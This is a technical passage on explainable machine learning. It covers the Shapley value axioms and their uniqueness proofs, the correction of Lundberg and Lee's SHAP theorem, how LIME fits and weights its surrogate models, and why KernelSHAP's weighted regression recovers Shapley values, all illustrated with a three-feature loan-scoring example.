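Something other than completeness has to justify the equal weighting of orders. Lloyd Shapley's answer, published in 1953, was to list conditions that any fair division should meet and to prove that only one rule meets them all. Textbooks usually give four, although Shapley's own list had three, one of which combined completeness with the null player axiom. For features, they are:

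- Completeness: the contributions sum to the gap.
- Symmetry: if adding feature i or feature j to any coalition without either gives the same score, the two features get equal contributions.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Linearity: if one table is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

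Game theorists normally assume that the empty coalition earns nothing, but the loan model gives it 40 points. This doesn't affect the Shapley contributions, because subtracting the empty score from every row leaves each marginal contribution unchanged (*Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, 2026).

Linearity is useful for models that average many smaller ones. If a forest's score is the average of 500 trees' scores, each feature's contribution to the forest is the average of its contributions to the trees, provided that all the trees use the same rule for absent features and the rule does not involve retraining. Linearity does not extend to nonlinear transformations of the score, so a feature's contribution to a probability of default is not a simple conversion of its contribution to the log odds.

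None of the four axioms follows from the other three. For each one, there is a rule that breaks it while meeting the rest.

| Axiom broken | A rule that meets the other three | Result for the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | the Banzhaf value | 11, 9, 4 |
| Symmetry | marginal contributions in the order 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 14 |
| Null player | equal shares of the gap for all features | 9, 9, 9 |
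| Linearity | equal shares of the gap for all features that ever change the score | 9, 9, 9 |

The failure of linearity is the hardest of these to see. Suppose one model uses only income and has a gap of 10, while another uses income and history and has a gap of 4. The rule in the bottom row gives income 10 and history 0 for the first model, and gives each feature 2 for the second. Linearity requires income to get 12 and history 2 for the sum of the two models, but the rule gives each feature 7.

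Sarpong and Commey outline the proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof breaks the table into bonuses, each added to the score when all the features in a certain group are present. The loan table has a bonus of 6 for income, 3 for history, 4 for income and history together, 2 for history and tenure together, and 12 for all three. The other two possible bonuses, for tenure alone and for income with tenure, are zero. The score in each row is 40 plus the bonuses for every group whose features are all present. With income and history, for instance, it is 40 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 53.

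The axioms settle each bonus separately. Consider the 4 points for income and history. In a table that contained only this bonus, tenure would never change the score, so it gets nothing. Income and history are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and completeness makes those amounts 2 and 2. By the same reasoning, the 12-point bonus splits into three 4s. Linearity then allows adding up the pieces:

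φ1 = 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, φ2 = 3 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10, φ3 = 1 + 4 = 5.

Every table breaks up into such bonuses in exactly one way, which leaves no room for a different answer.

The argument for giving this applicant's income 12 points rather than 13 depends on tables other than the applicant's. In the loan table itself, no feature is a null player and no two features are interchangeable, so completeness, symmetry and the null player axiom would allow any three numbers that sum to 27, including 27, 0 and 0. Those numbers fail only because a rule that produced them would violate an axiom on some other table. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms don't have to hold for every possible table. It is enough if they hold for the tables built by adding and subtracting the given table's "subgames", which cover only some of its features.

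### Young's monotonicity

Users of explanations may not care about linearity, which concerns how contributions behave when two tables are added together. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) replaces both linearity and the null player axiom with monotonicity. Under monotonicity, a player's share must not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition increases or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only rule that is complete, symmetric and monotonic in this sense. Young had in mind applications such as sharing the costs of a project while those costs change. A close counterpart in machine learning is comparing a model's explanations before and after retraining.

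The proof needs only a weaker condition, that a player's share stays the same when all of that player's marginal contributions stay the same. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives Young's theorem with both the stronger and the weaker condition. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, uses the weaker one in a proof that moves through a chain of games until all the players are interchangeable. The method works on the loan table, where two more tables, B and C, are enough to show that income must get 12.

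| Coalition | Loan table | Table B | Table C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 40 |
| 2 | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| 12 | 53 | 50 | 44 |
| 13 | 46 | 52 | 44 |
| 23 | 45 | 50 | 44 |
| 123 | 67 | 72 | 64 |

In table C, all three features are interchangeable and the gap is 24, so symmetry and completeness give each feature 8. History has the same marginal contributions in table B as in table C (0 to the empty coalition, 4 to either other feature and 20 to both), so it must also get 8 in table B. The gap in table B is 32, which leaves 24 for income and tenure. These two are interchangeable in table B, so each gets 12. Income has the same marginal contributions in the loan table as in table B (6, 10, 6 and 22), so it must get 12 in the loan table too. Similar chains give 10 for history and 5 for tenure.

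Symmetry does essential work at two points in this argument, in table C and again in table B.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

Lundberg and Lee applied Young's result to additive explanations. They state in Theorem 1 that only one additive surrogate has three particular properties, and that its contributions are the Shapley values.

Local accuracy means, as before, that the surrogate matches the full score, which amounts to completeness if the base score is the empty score.

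Missingness requires a contribution of zero for any feature that is absent from the input. Suppose an explanation of a letter has one feature for every word in a vocabulary of 10,000, and the letter contains 200 of them. The other 9,800 words get zero. The null player axiom is similar, but it concerns features that are present and make no difference to the output. Missingness has no effect on the loan explanation, since the applicant supplied all three features. Lundberg and Lee observe that all six methods they unified satisfy it.

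Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, the feature's contribution in the explanation must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, show that a common way of explaining decision trees violates consistency. The method follows an input down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. They compare two trees that predict a score from fever and cough. In one, the score is high only if both symptoms are present. The other is the same except that a cough also adds something by itself. Suppose that both symptoms together are worth 80 points, that a cough alone adds 10 in the second tree, and that all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms:

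| | Tree 1: fever, then cough | Tree 2: cough, then fever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average output at each step | 20, 40, 80 | 25, 50, 90 |
| Path method: fever, cough | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Shapley value: fever, cough | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

Cough matters more in the second tree, yet the path method lowers its contribution from 40 to 25, whereas the Shapley value raises it from 30 to 35. The path method is complete for both trees because it amounts to adding the features in a single order. It is inconsistent because that order follows the tree's splits, and the two trees split on the symptoms in different orders.

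### Why symmetry has to be on the list

Young's theorem requires symmetry, but Theorem 1 does not mention it. Lundberg and Lee argued that symmetry was redundant because consistency already implied it. Van Batenburg disproves this using a model with two features that scores 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are both 1.5. But a rule that always removes feature 1 first and feature 2 second gives them 2 and 1, because the first removal lowers the score from 3 to 1 and the second lowers it from 1 to 0.

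This rule meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. It is locally accurate because the intermediate scores cancel. It satisfies missingness because it assigns zero to absent features by definition. It is consistent because each feature's contribution is one of that feature's marginal contributions, so it can't fall if none of them falls. The tree method, by contrast, did not use a single order for every model.

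Theorem 1 as printed is therefore false, and so is Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Van Batenburg traces the error to a step in the supplementary proof that exchanges two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

The three properties also permit stranger rules. For example, a rule could add 100 to income's Shapley value and subtract 100 from history's for every model that scores this applicant. The contributions for the loan would then be 112, −90 and 5, which still sum to 27. The rule would still be consistent, because it makes the same adjustments for every model. But if a model ignored the application and always returned 40, the rule would still assign 100 points to income. Without symmetry, the three properties therefore do not guarantee that a feature with no effect gets a contribution of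 zero.

Van Batenburg found two further faults. The formula printed in Theorem 1 pairs the weights with the wrong coalitions, because it uses the coalition's size after feature i has joined instead of before. For the full loan application, the printed weight contains (3 − 3 − 1)! = (−1)!, which is undefined. The paper's earlier formula for Shapley regression values has the correct weights.

The other fault appears when symmetry is added back. Suppose an input lacks feature 2, and the scores are 0 for neither feature, 1 for either alone and 2 for both. Missingness requires feature 2 to get 0. Symmetry then requires feature 1 to get 0 as well, but local accuracy requires it to get 1, so no explanation can satisfy all the conditions. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to the features present in the input and the coalitions among them. By the repaired theorem, the Shapley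 values of the present features are the only explanation that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and the restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. When nothing is missing, as with the loan, the restrictions make no difference.

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still repeat the version without symmetry. SHAP values already satisfy symmetry, so the correction doesn't change them. But the argument for using them now includes symmetry as a condition, which a user might have reasons to reject.

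*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a note that makes the same correction, explains what such reasons could be. Symmetry prevents the explanation from using knowledge from outside the model. A lender who knows that income usually affects repayment history, and not the reverse, might want income to enter first. The resulting explanation would be complete and consistent, but two features with identical effects on the score could get different contributions. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the explanation should describe only the model or also the circumstances behind the data.

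Lundberg and Lee found some evidence that people divide credit as the Shapley value does. They asked online participants to assign credit for the outcomes in two short stories. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only one of fever and cough, but 2 with both. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so for a patient with both, each has a Shapley value of 1. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned a dollar for each correct answer of the best among them, which gives Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. The participants' answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the results of LIME or the original DeepLIFT. The evidence is modest because the comparison used the most common answer among 30 people for one story and 52 for the other, and the stories had only two and three features.

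### One answer for each table

Even the repaired theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function. Lundberg and Lee say the explanation is unique "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given way of turning a coalition into something the model can score. For the model f = x1 with a correlated second feature, the marginal rule gave contributions of 2 and 0, and the conditional rule gave 1.2 and 0.8. Both pairs are Shapley values, and each is the only pair that satisfies the axioms for its own value function. A lender who defends a contribution as the unique fair one has still chosen the value function used to calculate it.

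The choice of features also affects the contributions. Suppose the lender reports repayment history and job tenure as a single feature called "track record". The model, the applicant and the method of filling in missing values stay the same, and the new table keeps four of the original eight rows: 40 for no features, 46 for income, 45 for track record and 67 for both. Income now gets ½(6 + 22) = 14 points, up from 12, and track record gets ½(5 + 21) = 13, down from the 15 that history and tenure had between them.

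## How does LIME fit its weights?

LIME starts from regression instead of fairness axioms, and it finds its contributions in six steps.

1. Choose the features, such as the distinct words in a letter.
2. Make several thousand copies of the input, each with a random set of features removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a closeness between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the original it keeps.
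5. Fit an additive surrogate to the scores, with close copies counting for more and a penalty for complexity.
6. Show the user the largest contributions.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g that minimizes

L(g) + Ω(g), where L(g) = Σ π(z) [v(z) − g(z)]².

The sum runs over the copies z, where v(z) is the model's score, g(z) is the surrogate's score, and π(z) is the closeness. The loss L is a sum of squared errors, each weighted by closeness. An error on a copy with a closeness of 0.1 adds a tenth as much to L as the same error on a perfect copy.

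LIME measures closeness with an exponential kernel, π(z) = exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and ν is the kernel width. (The 2016 paper writes σ² for 2ν².) When ν is small, only copies very similar to the original get much weight, and as ν grows, the weights of all copies approach equality.

The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. In the 2016 paper, it limits the explanation to K features by being zero if at most K features have nonzero contributions and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with a lasso and then refits their contributions by least squares. If every loan coalition counts equally and K is 2, LIME drops job tenure and returns a base score of 37.5, with contributions of 11 points for income and 9 for repayment history.

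When the user turns feature selection off, LIME's software uses ridge regression, whose loss includes λ times the sum of the squared contributions, with λ = 1 by default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that the default penalty has almost no effect with 5,000 copies. In their test, the contributions didn't visibly shrink until λ reached about 1,000.

### Words, patches and columns

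The LIME software has separate versions for text, images and tables, which differ in more than their choice of features. The defaults below come from Garreau and von Luxburg; Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*; and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature | a distinct word, with all its occurrences | a patch of similar pixels | a column, reduced to the range that contains its value |
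| How LIME makes a copy | draws how many words to delete, then which ones | keeps each patch with probability ½ | draws a range for each column, then a value within it |
| A removed feature becomes | a gap in the text | the patch's average colour, or a colour the user picks | a value from a different range |
| Distance D | cosine distance | cosine distance | square root of the number of columns that changed range |
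| Copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Kernel width ν | 0.25 | 0.25 | √(0.75M) |

For text and images, the cosine distance is 1 − √(1 − t), where t is the share of features removed. At the default width, a letter with half its words deleted has a closeness of 0.50, and one with 90% deleted has a closeness of 0.02.

For tables, LIME first divides each column of the training data into quarters with equal numbers of rows. For each copy, it picks a quarter at random in every column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that quarter. The presence indicator is 1 if the copy's value lies in the same quarter as the original's. A loan explanation therefore gives a contribution to "income in the top quarter", not to the applicant's exact income. With three columns, on average one copy in 64 keeps all three features and 27 in 64 keep none.

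Two applicants whose values fall in the same quarters get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. LIME also draws each column independently so, like the marginal rule, it can produce combinations that never occur in the data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists this among LIME's limitations, along with the difficulty of choosing a kernel width when there are many features.

At the default width for tables, the least similar copy still counts about half as much as the most similar one. A copy that changed range in all M columns has D² = M, so its closeness is exp(−M/(1.5M)), or about 0.51, however many columns there are. The kernel therefore favours close copies only weakly, and the explanation is local mainly because its features are the applicant's own quarters.

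### Why the contributions can miss the gap

The loss adds up errors over thousands of copies and doesn't require an exact fit on the complete input or the empty one. The surrogate can therefore miss both scores if that improves the fit elsewhere. We can see this without sampling noise in the loan table by scoring each of the eight coalitions once. We use the kernel from the table version, which gives a coalition with r features removed a closeness of exp(−r/(2ν²)).

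| Kernel width ν | Base score | Income | Repayment history | Job tenure | Sum of contributions | Surrogate's full score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very large | 35.5 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 24 | 59.5 |
| 1.5 (default for three columns) | 34.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 18.9 | 18.8 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| close to 0 | 10 | 22 | 21 | 14 | 57 | 67 |

The model's base score is 40 and its score for the complete application is 67, a difference of 27. A very wide kernel gives the Banzhaf values. As the kernel narrows, each contribution approaches the drop in score from removing that feature alone from the complete application. The surrogate then matches the model's score for the complete application, but its base score is 30 points too low. At the default width, the contributions add up to almost exactly 27, but only because the surrogate is about 6 points too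 low on both scores and the errors happen to cancel. KernelSHAP removes these errors by using a different kernel, which the next section describes.

LIME's contributions for a group of patches can add up to much less than the drop in score when those patches are removed. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a model that returns 1 if all the pixels of a fixed shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over p patches, LIME gives each a contribution of about 1/2^(p−1). The two researchers confirmed this on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 copies per run. With four patches, the contributions are about ⅛ each and ½ in total, although removing the shape lowers the score by 1.

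With tabular data, the surrogate cannot match the model exactly on every input because LIME bins feature values into quartiles. Inputs whose features all fall in the same quartiles get the same total score from the surrogate, but the model usually gives them different scores.

### What the theory predicts

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME. It covers a simplified version for tabular data, with normally distributed data, no penalty, and distances measured between the actual values instead of the quarters they fall in. As the number of copies grows, the contributions approach fixed values. For a linear model, these values have an explicit formula in which each contribution is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature, so features the model doesn't use get zero.

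The factor of proportionality, however, varies between features and depends on the kernel width. For the model f = 10x1 − 10x2, which ignored eight other features, LIME gave x1 a contribution of about 11.4 and x2 about −4.1 with a width of 1 and 10,000 copies. Unequal sizes alone are not a fault, since Shapley contributions also depend on how far each feature's value lies from its average. But at a width of 0.53, the contribution of x2 was zero while that of x1 was not. The formula also shows that using more copies generally does not eliminate the surrogate's error at the explained input.

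Their later paper covers the default table version and partly removes this worry. For a linear model with coefficient w_i, the contribution is

φ_i = w_i × (mean of the copies' values in the input's own range − average of the means in the other ranges).

The number of ranges can hide a feature of a linear model, although the kernel width can't because it no longer appears in the formula. For example, if a column is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1, four ranges give means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the contribution is w_i × (2.5 + 0.83), or 3.33w_i. With five ranges, the input falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0. The other four means also average 0, so the contribution is 0 whatever the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with ten such columns and 100 runs of 5,000 copies, in which going from four ranges to five brought every contribution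 close to zero. Small changes in the input can have as large an effect. With four ranges, moving from 1 to −1 changes the contribution from 3.33w_i to −3.33w_i.

For nonlinear models the width matters again. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel regression (a flexible nonlinear model) trained on wine data, one feature's contribution changed sign as they varied the width, so they recommend wide kernels. They also state that all contributions go to zero as the kernel narrows, but this can't be true of the unpenalized regression, since their formula for linear models does not contain the width. In the software, the contributions probably shrink because the ridge penalty outweighs the data once nearly every copy has a closeness near zero.

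Mardaoui and Garreau obtained similar results for text. They studied linear models that represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. For these models, LIME's contribution for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel, but the formula closely matched 100 runs of LIME at the default width. In one nonlinear example, the contribution of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width of 0.25 is not far from where the sign changes, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

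LIME shares some properties with the Shapley value. In all three versions, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, apart from noise and a small effect of the penalty. The table version also gives zero to features that the model never uses.

### Different runs, different weights

Each run draws new copies, so the contributions change from run to run. In theory, this noise is guaranteed to disappear with enough copies, but the theory gives little indication of how many are needed. The bound for text contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which at the default width is e^160, a number with 70 digits. Experiments are needed to determine whether 5,000 copies are enough in practice.

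Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built a dataset with eight features and six regions. Three features determined the class within each region, and those three varied by region. They trained a random forest, ran LIME 100 times on one point per region, and recorded the top three features each time. Different runs sometimes selected different features. In some regions, LIME also ranked the features that separate the regions above those that matter inside them, and drawing more copies would not fix this error. For one point, drawing the copies ten times closer to the input recovered the right features. Selections could be very stable on real data, where the top words for one news article did not vary over 100 runs.

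The stability of LIME's explanations depends heavily on the choice of features. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a neural network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. They compared ways of dividing the page into patches, including Quickshift, the default in LIME's image version. The rank correlation below measures how well repeated runs agree on the order of the patches, with 1 for perfect agreement. R² is the share of the variation in the copies' scores that the surrogate accounts for.

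| Patches | Rank correlation between runs | Surrogate's R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC, a method that makes more compact patches | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around the text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Part of the difference probably comes from the number of patches, because with more patches LIME has to estimate more contributions from the same copies. Adding a 4 × 4 grid to the text boxes gave a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the finer grid. Stability also does not guarantee a good fit, since SLIC was much more stable than Quickshift but had a lower R².

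Other recent tests found less variation. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images, with the patches held fixed, gave an average agreement of 0.889 on the ranking of the top ten patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared LIME with KernelSHAP on a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. LIME's feature rankings had a median correlation of 0.944 between runs, compared with 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the top three features typically stayed the same with both methods. Age's share of the total contribution varied about five times as much with LIME. However, KernelSHAP used more model evaluations, since it averaged each of 1,500 coalitions over 40 background rows, while LIME scored 5,000 copies once each.

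In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) gave LIME and SHAP the same sample-size setting and ran each 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. They measured how far down the ranking the features remained clearly separated. For a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 0% to 36%.

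Several variants of LIME reduce the noise. In one setting, *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports that the agreement between the features selected in different runs was 0.79 for standard LIME and 0.97 for a variant called S-LIME. Variants that replace the random copies with real data points reached 1. This perfect agreement doesn't show that the explanations are correct, because a method that uses the same points every time also repeats its mistakes.

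### The case for LIME

The kernel width is a drawback when nobody knows how to set it, but it lets users choose what the weights measure, while the Shapley value has no such setting. An applicant who wants to know how many points they would lose if one item were missing can use a narrow kernel, which gives 22, 21 and 14 points for the loan. A wide kernel averages over all combinations of missing items.

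LIME's explanations can also be short. A letter may contain hundreds of distinct words, and few readers would study a contribution for each. With K = 10, LIME fits a surrogate to only ten words, which makes the fit worse if the other words matter.

Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested estimating how closely the surrogate matches the model on the copies and showing users the result with the explanation. In Patel's study the median R² was 0.545, or about 0.62 with LIME's default binning, so the surrogate typically left over a third of the variation unexplained. Even a good R² doesn't guarantee accuracy at the input being explained. For the loan, the equally weighted fit has an R² of 0.79, but its largest error, 7.5 points, is on the complete application.

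The 2016 paper tested whether LIME's explanations were useful. One experiment used decision trees and logistic regressions that classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, so the words each model used were known. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of these words. The experiment tested which features LIME selects but didn't test the sizes of their contributions.

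In another experiment, online workers chose between two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had learned from misleading details such as email headers. It scored 94.0% on the original test data, against 88.6% for a cleaned-up version, but 57.3% on newly collected web pages, against 69.0%. Each setting had 100 participants, who saw six-word explanations for each of six posts. They were good at picking the classifier that scored higher on the web pages, and chose better with LIME than with a method that removes the most influential words one by one. In a follow-up, workers marked words for deletion over three rounds of retraining, which raised the worse classifier's accuracy on the web pages.

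The best-known experiment used a classifier of wolves and huskies that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained to rely on snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and the flaw was crude, covering large patches of the image. The result is good evidence that LIME can expose that kind of flaw, but little evidence about whether a patch with twice the contribution mattered twice as much.

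## Which weighted regression turns a LIME-style fit into Shapley values?

LIME's contributions depend on a kernel and a penalty that somebody has to choose. Lundberg and Lee looked for the choices that would make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. Theorem 2 of Lundberg and Lee gives the answer: no penalty, squared error as the loss, and for a coalition of s features the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

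where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

LIME gives a coalition less weight the more features it lacks. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a coalition with only one feature has the same weight as a coalition that lacks only one. With ten features, each of these coalitions has a weight of 1/10, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700. There are 252 coalitions of five, so their total weight is 0.36, compared with 1 for the ten single-feature coalitions.

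With three features, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to every coalition of one or two features. In the loan example, the kernel therefore weights the six middle rows of the table equally, and it differs from equal weighting only in the top and bottom rows.

### The two infinite weights

For the empty coalition s is 0, and for the full coalition M − s is 0. Either way the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. Any error in those two rows would make the loss infinite, so the surrogate has to match both exactly:

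φ0 = v(no features), and φ0 + Σ φ_i = v(all features).

The first equation sets the base score equal to the empty score. Subtracting it from the second gives completeness. Together, the two equations leave M − 1 of the surrogate's M + 1 numbers free to fit the other 2^M − 2 rows. The loan example has two free numbers and six such rows.

Software can't use infinite weights directly. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two equations to eliminate two unknowns, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes them as constraints on the regression. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions a cruder option, which is to replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million. On the loan table, giving the empty and full feature sets a weight of 1 each produces contributions of 11.6, 9.6 and 4.6. With a weight of 100, all three are within 0.005 of the Shapley values of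 12, 10 and 5, and with a million the difference is negligible.

Lundberg and Lee's proof also uses a finite weight that grows without limit. It assumes that the best surrogates for ever larger weights approach the best surrogate for infinite weight. Van Batenburg points out that this step needs its own proof, because minimization and limits can't always be exchanged. He avoids the problem by imposing the two equations from the start. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), which extends the regression to interactions, includes a theorem that a large weight on the two ends yields the Shapley value.

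### From the regression to the Shapley value

Van Batenburg's proof inverts a matrix and then works through the coefficient of every score. Comparing the features in pairs gives a shorter proof.

Fix the base score at the empty score, and let e(S) be the error on coalition S, meaning the table's score minus the surrogate's. The regression minimizes Σ π(s) e(S)² over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, while the contributions must sum to the gap. Under that constraint, one feature's contribution can rise only if another's falls. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of credit from feature j to feature i must leave the loss unchanged. Raising φ_i lowers e(S) for every coalition that contains i, so the condition is that

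Σ π(s) e(S), taken over the coalitions that contain i, is the same for every feature i.

Now subtract the condition for j from the condition for i. Coalitions that contain both features cancel. The remaining ones come in pairs, T with i added and T with j added, where T contains neither feature. Writing t for the size of T and solving for the contributions gives

φ_i − φ_j = Σ_T π(t + 1) [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})] / Σ_T π(t + 1).

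The difference between two contributions is therefore a weighted average of what happens to the score when one feature takes the other's place. This holds for any positive weights that depend only on size. The Shapley kernel matters because it simplifies to

π(s) = 1 / [M · C(M − 2, s − 1)].

There are C(M − 2, t) coalitions T of size t, so each size has the same total weight, 1/M. With M − 1 possible sizes, each T gets a share of 1/[(M − 1) · C(M − 2, t)] in the average.

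The Shapley formula leads to the same shares. In φ_i − φ_j, the score difference for T appears twice, once with the Shapley weight for coalitions of size t and once with the weight for size t + 1. Their sum is

t!(M − t − 1)!/M! + (t + 1)!(M − t − 2)!/M! = t!(M − t − 2)!/(M − 1)!,

which is again 1/[(M − 1) · C(M − 2, t)]. The regression and the Shapley formula agree on every difference between two contributions and on the total, so they agree on every contribution.

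For the loan, replacing repayment history with income raises the score by 3 points when nothing else is present (46 − 43) and by 1 when job tenure is present (46 − 45), an average of 2. Replacing job tenure with repayment history raises it by 3 when nothing else is present (43 − 40) and by 7 when income is present (53 − 46), an average of 5. The only contributions with those differences and a sum of 27 are 12 for income, 10 for repayment history and 5 for job tenure.

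The surrogate's errors also satisfy the optimality condition, because they add up to the same total for each feature. In the middle rows that include income, the surrogate is too high by 6, 9 and 11 points, a total of 26. The errors are 7, 9 and 10 for history and 5, 11 and 10 for tenure, which also total 26 each. Moving one point of credit from tenure to income would raise the sum of squared errors from 412 to 416.

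*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) proves the theorem another way. The Shapley values and the regression solution are both linear in the scores, so it is enough to show that they agree for tables of scores with a 1 in one row and 0 in the others.

### Three fits to the loan table

The table below compares three weightings. The middle one doubles the weight for each additional feature kept, so it favours coalitions close to the complete application, as LIME does. It is an illustration, not LIME's own kernel. The kernel in LIME's version for tabular data would have this shape only at a width of about 0.85, well below the default for three columns.

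| | Equal weights | Weights proportional to 2^s | Shapley weights, both ends fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base score | 35.5 | 30.2 | 40 |
| Income | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Repayment history | 9 | 12.3 | 10 |
| Job tenure | 4 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Sum of contributions | 24 | 33 | 27 |
| Surrogate's full score | 59.5 | 63.2 | 67 |
| Squared error, equal weights | 118 | 177 | 412 |
| Squared error, 2^s weights | 631 | 453 | 1,428 |
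| Squared error, Shapley weights | infinite | infinite | 137 |

Each surrogate has the smallest error under its own weighting. All three rank the features in the same order, but only the last one accounts for exactly 27 points.

With equal weights, the contributions are the Banzhaf values. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that codes a present feature as +½ and an absent one as −½. Any two features have the same code in exactly half of all coalitions, so their columns are uncorrelated and the regression finds each contribution separately. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) shows that a regression on one feature alone gives the same number. Income's contribution is 11, the mean score of the four coalitions with income (53) minus the mean of the four without it (42).

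The 2^s fit belongs to a family that the same two mathematicians had studied earlier. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010), the weight of a coalition is the probability that it forms when each feature joins independently. If every feature joins with probability p, equal weights correspond to p = ½ and the 2^s weights to p = ⅔. Income's contribution to the loan is then

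6 + 4p + 12p².

Income adds 6 points by itself, another 4 if history is also present, and another 12 if both other features are present. If each of the other features is present independently with probability p, income adds 6 + 4p + 12p² points on average, which is 11 when p is ½ and 14 when p is ⅔.

Averaging over p from 0 to 1 gives 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, the Shapley value. Marichal and Mathonet therefore interpret the Shapley value as a centre of mass of the whole family. The three contributions sum to 9 + 12p + 36p², which averages to 27. A single p of about 0.56 also gives a total of 27 here, but another table would need a different p. For the loan, LIME's default width happens to correspond to a p close to 0.56, which is why its contributions nearly summed to the gap.

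The first two fits in the table are still consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense, because each contribution is an average of marginal contributions with fixed positive weights. However, the two fits do not satisfy completeness.

### Older results from game theory

Lundberg and Lee noted in a footnote that an equivalent result already existed in econometrics. Game theorists had been approximating tables of scores by sums for decades, usually under the name "least-squares values".

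Hammer and Holzman showed that the best unweighted, unconstrained fit gives the Banzhaf values. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu and colleagues describe this result as covering only tables of zeros and ones in which adding a player never lowers the score, and they present their own regression as the first to recover the Banzhaf values exactly for any table. But Marichal and Mathonet (2010) describe the older result as covering functions with arbitrary real values, and they include no such restriction when they discuss its formulas. If Marichal and Mathonet are right, the regression in *Kernel Banzhaf* is Hammer and Holzman's with the players coded differently. It has no constant, but this doesn't affect the contributions because a player's presence is coded as +½ and absence as −½.

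Charnes and colleagues (1988) solved the version in which the contributions must sum to the gap, for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size. They obtained the Shapley value as a special case, almost thirty years before KernelSHAP. Even with this constraint, the contributions depend on the choice of weights. In the loan table, they are 12, 9 and 6 if only the single-feature rows count, and 12, 11 and 4 if only the two-feature rows count. Both sets sum to 27, and the Shapley values lie halfway between them.

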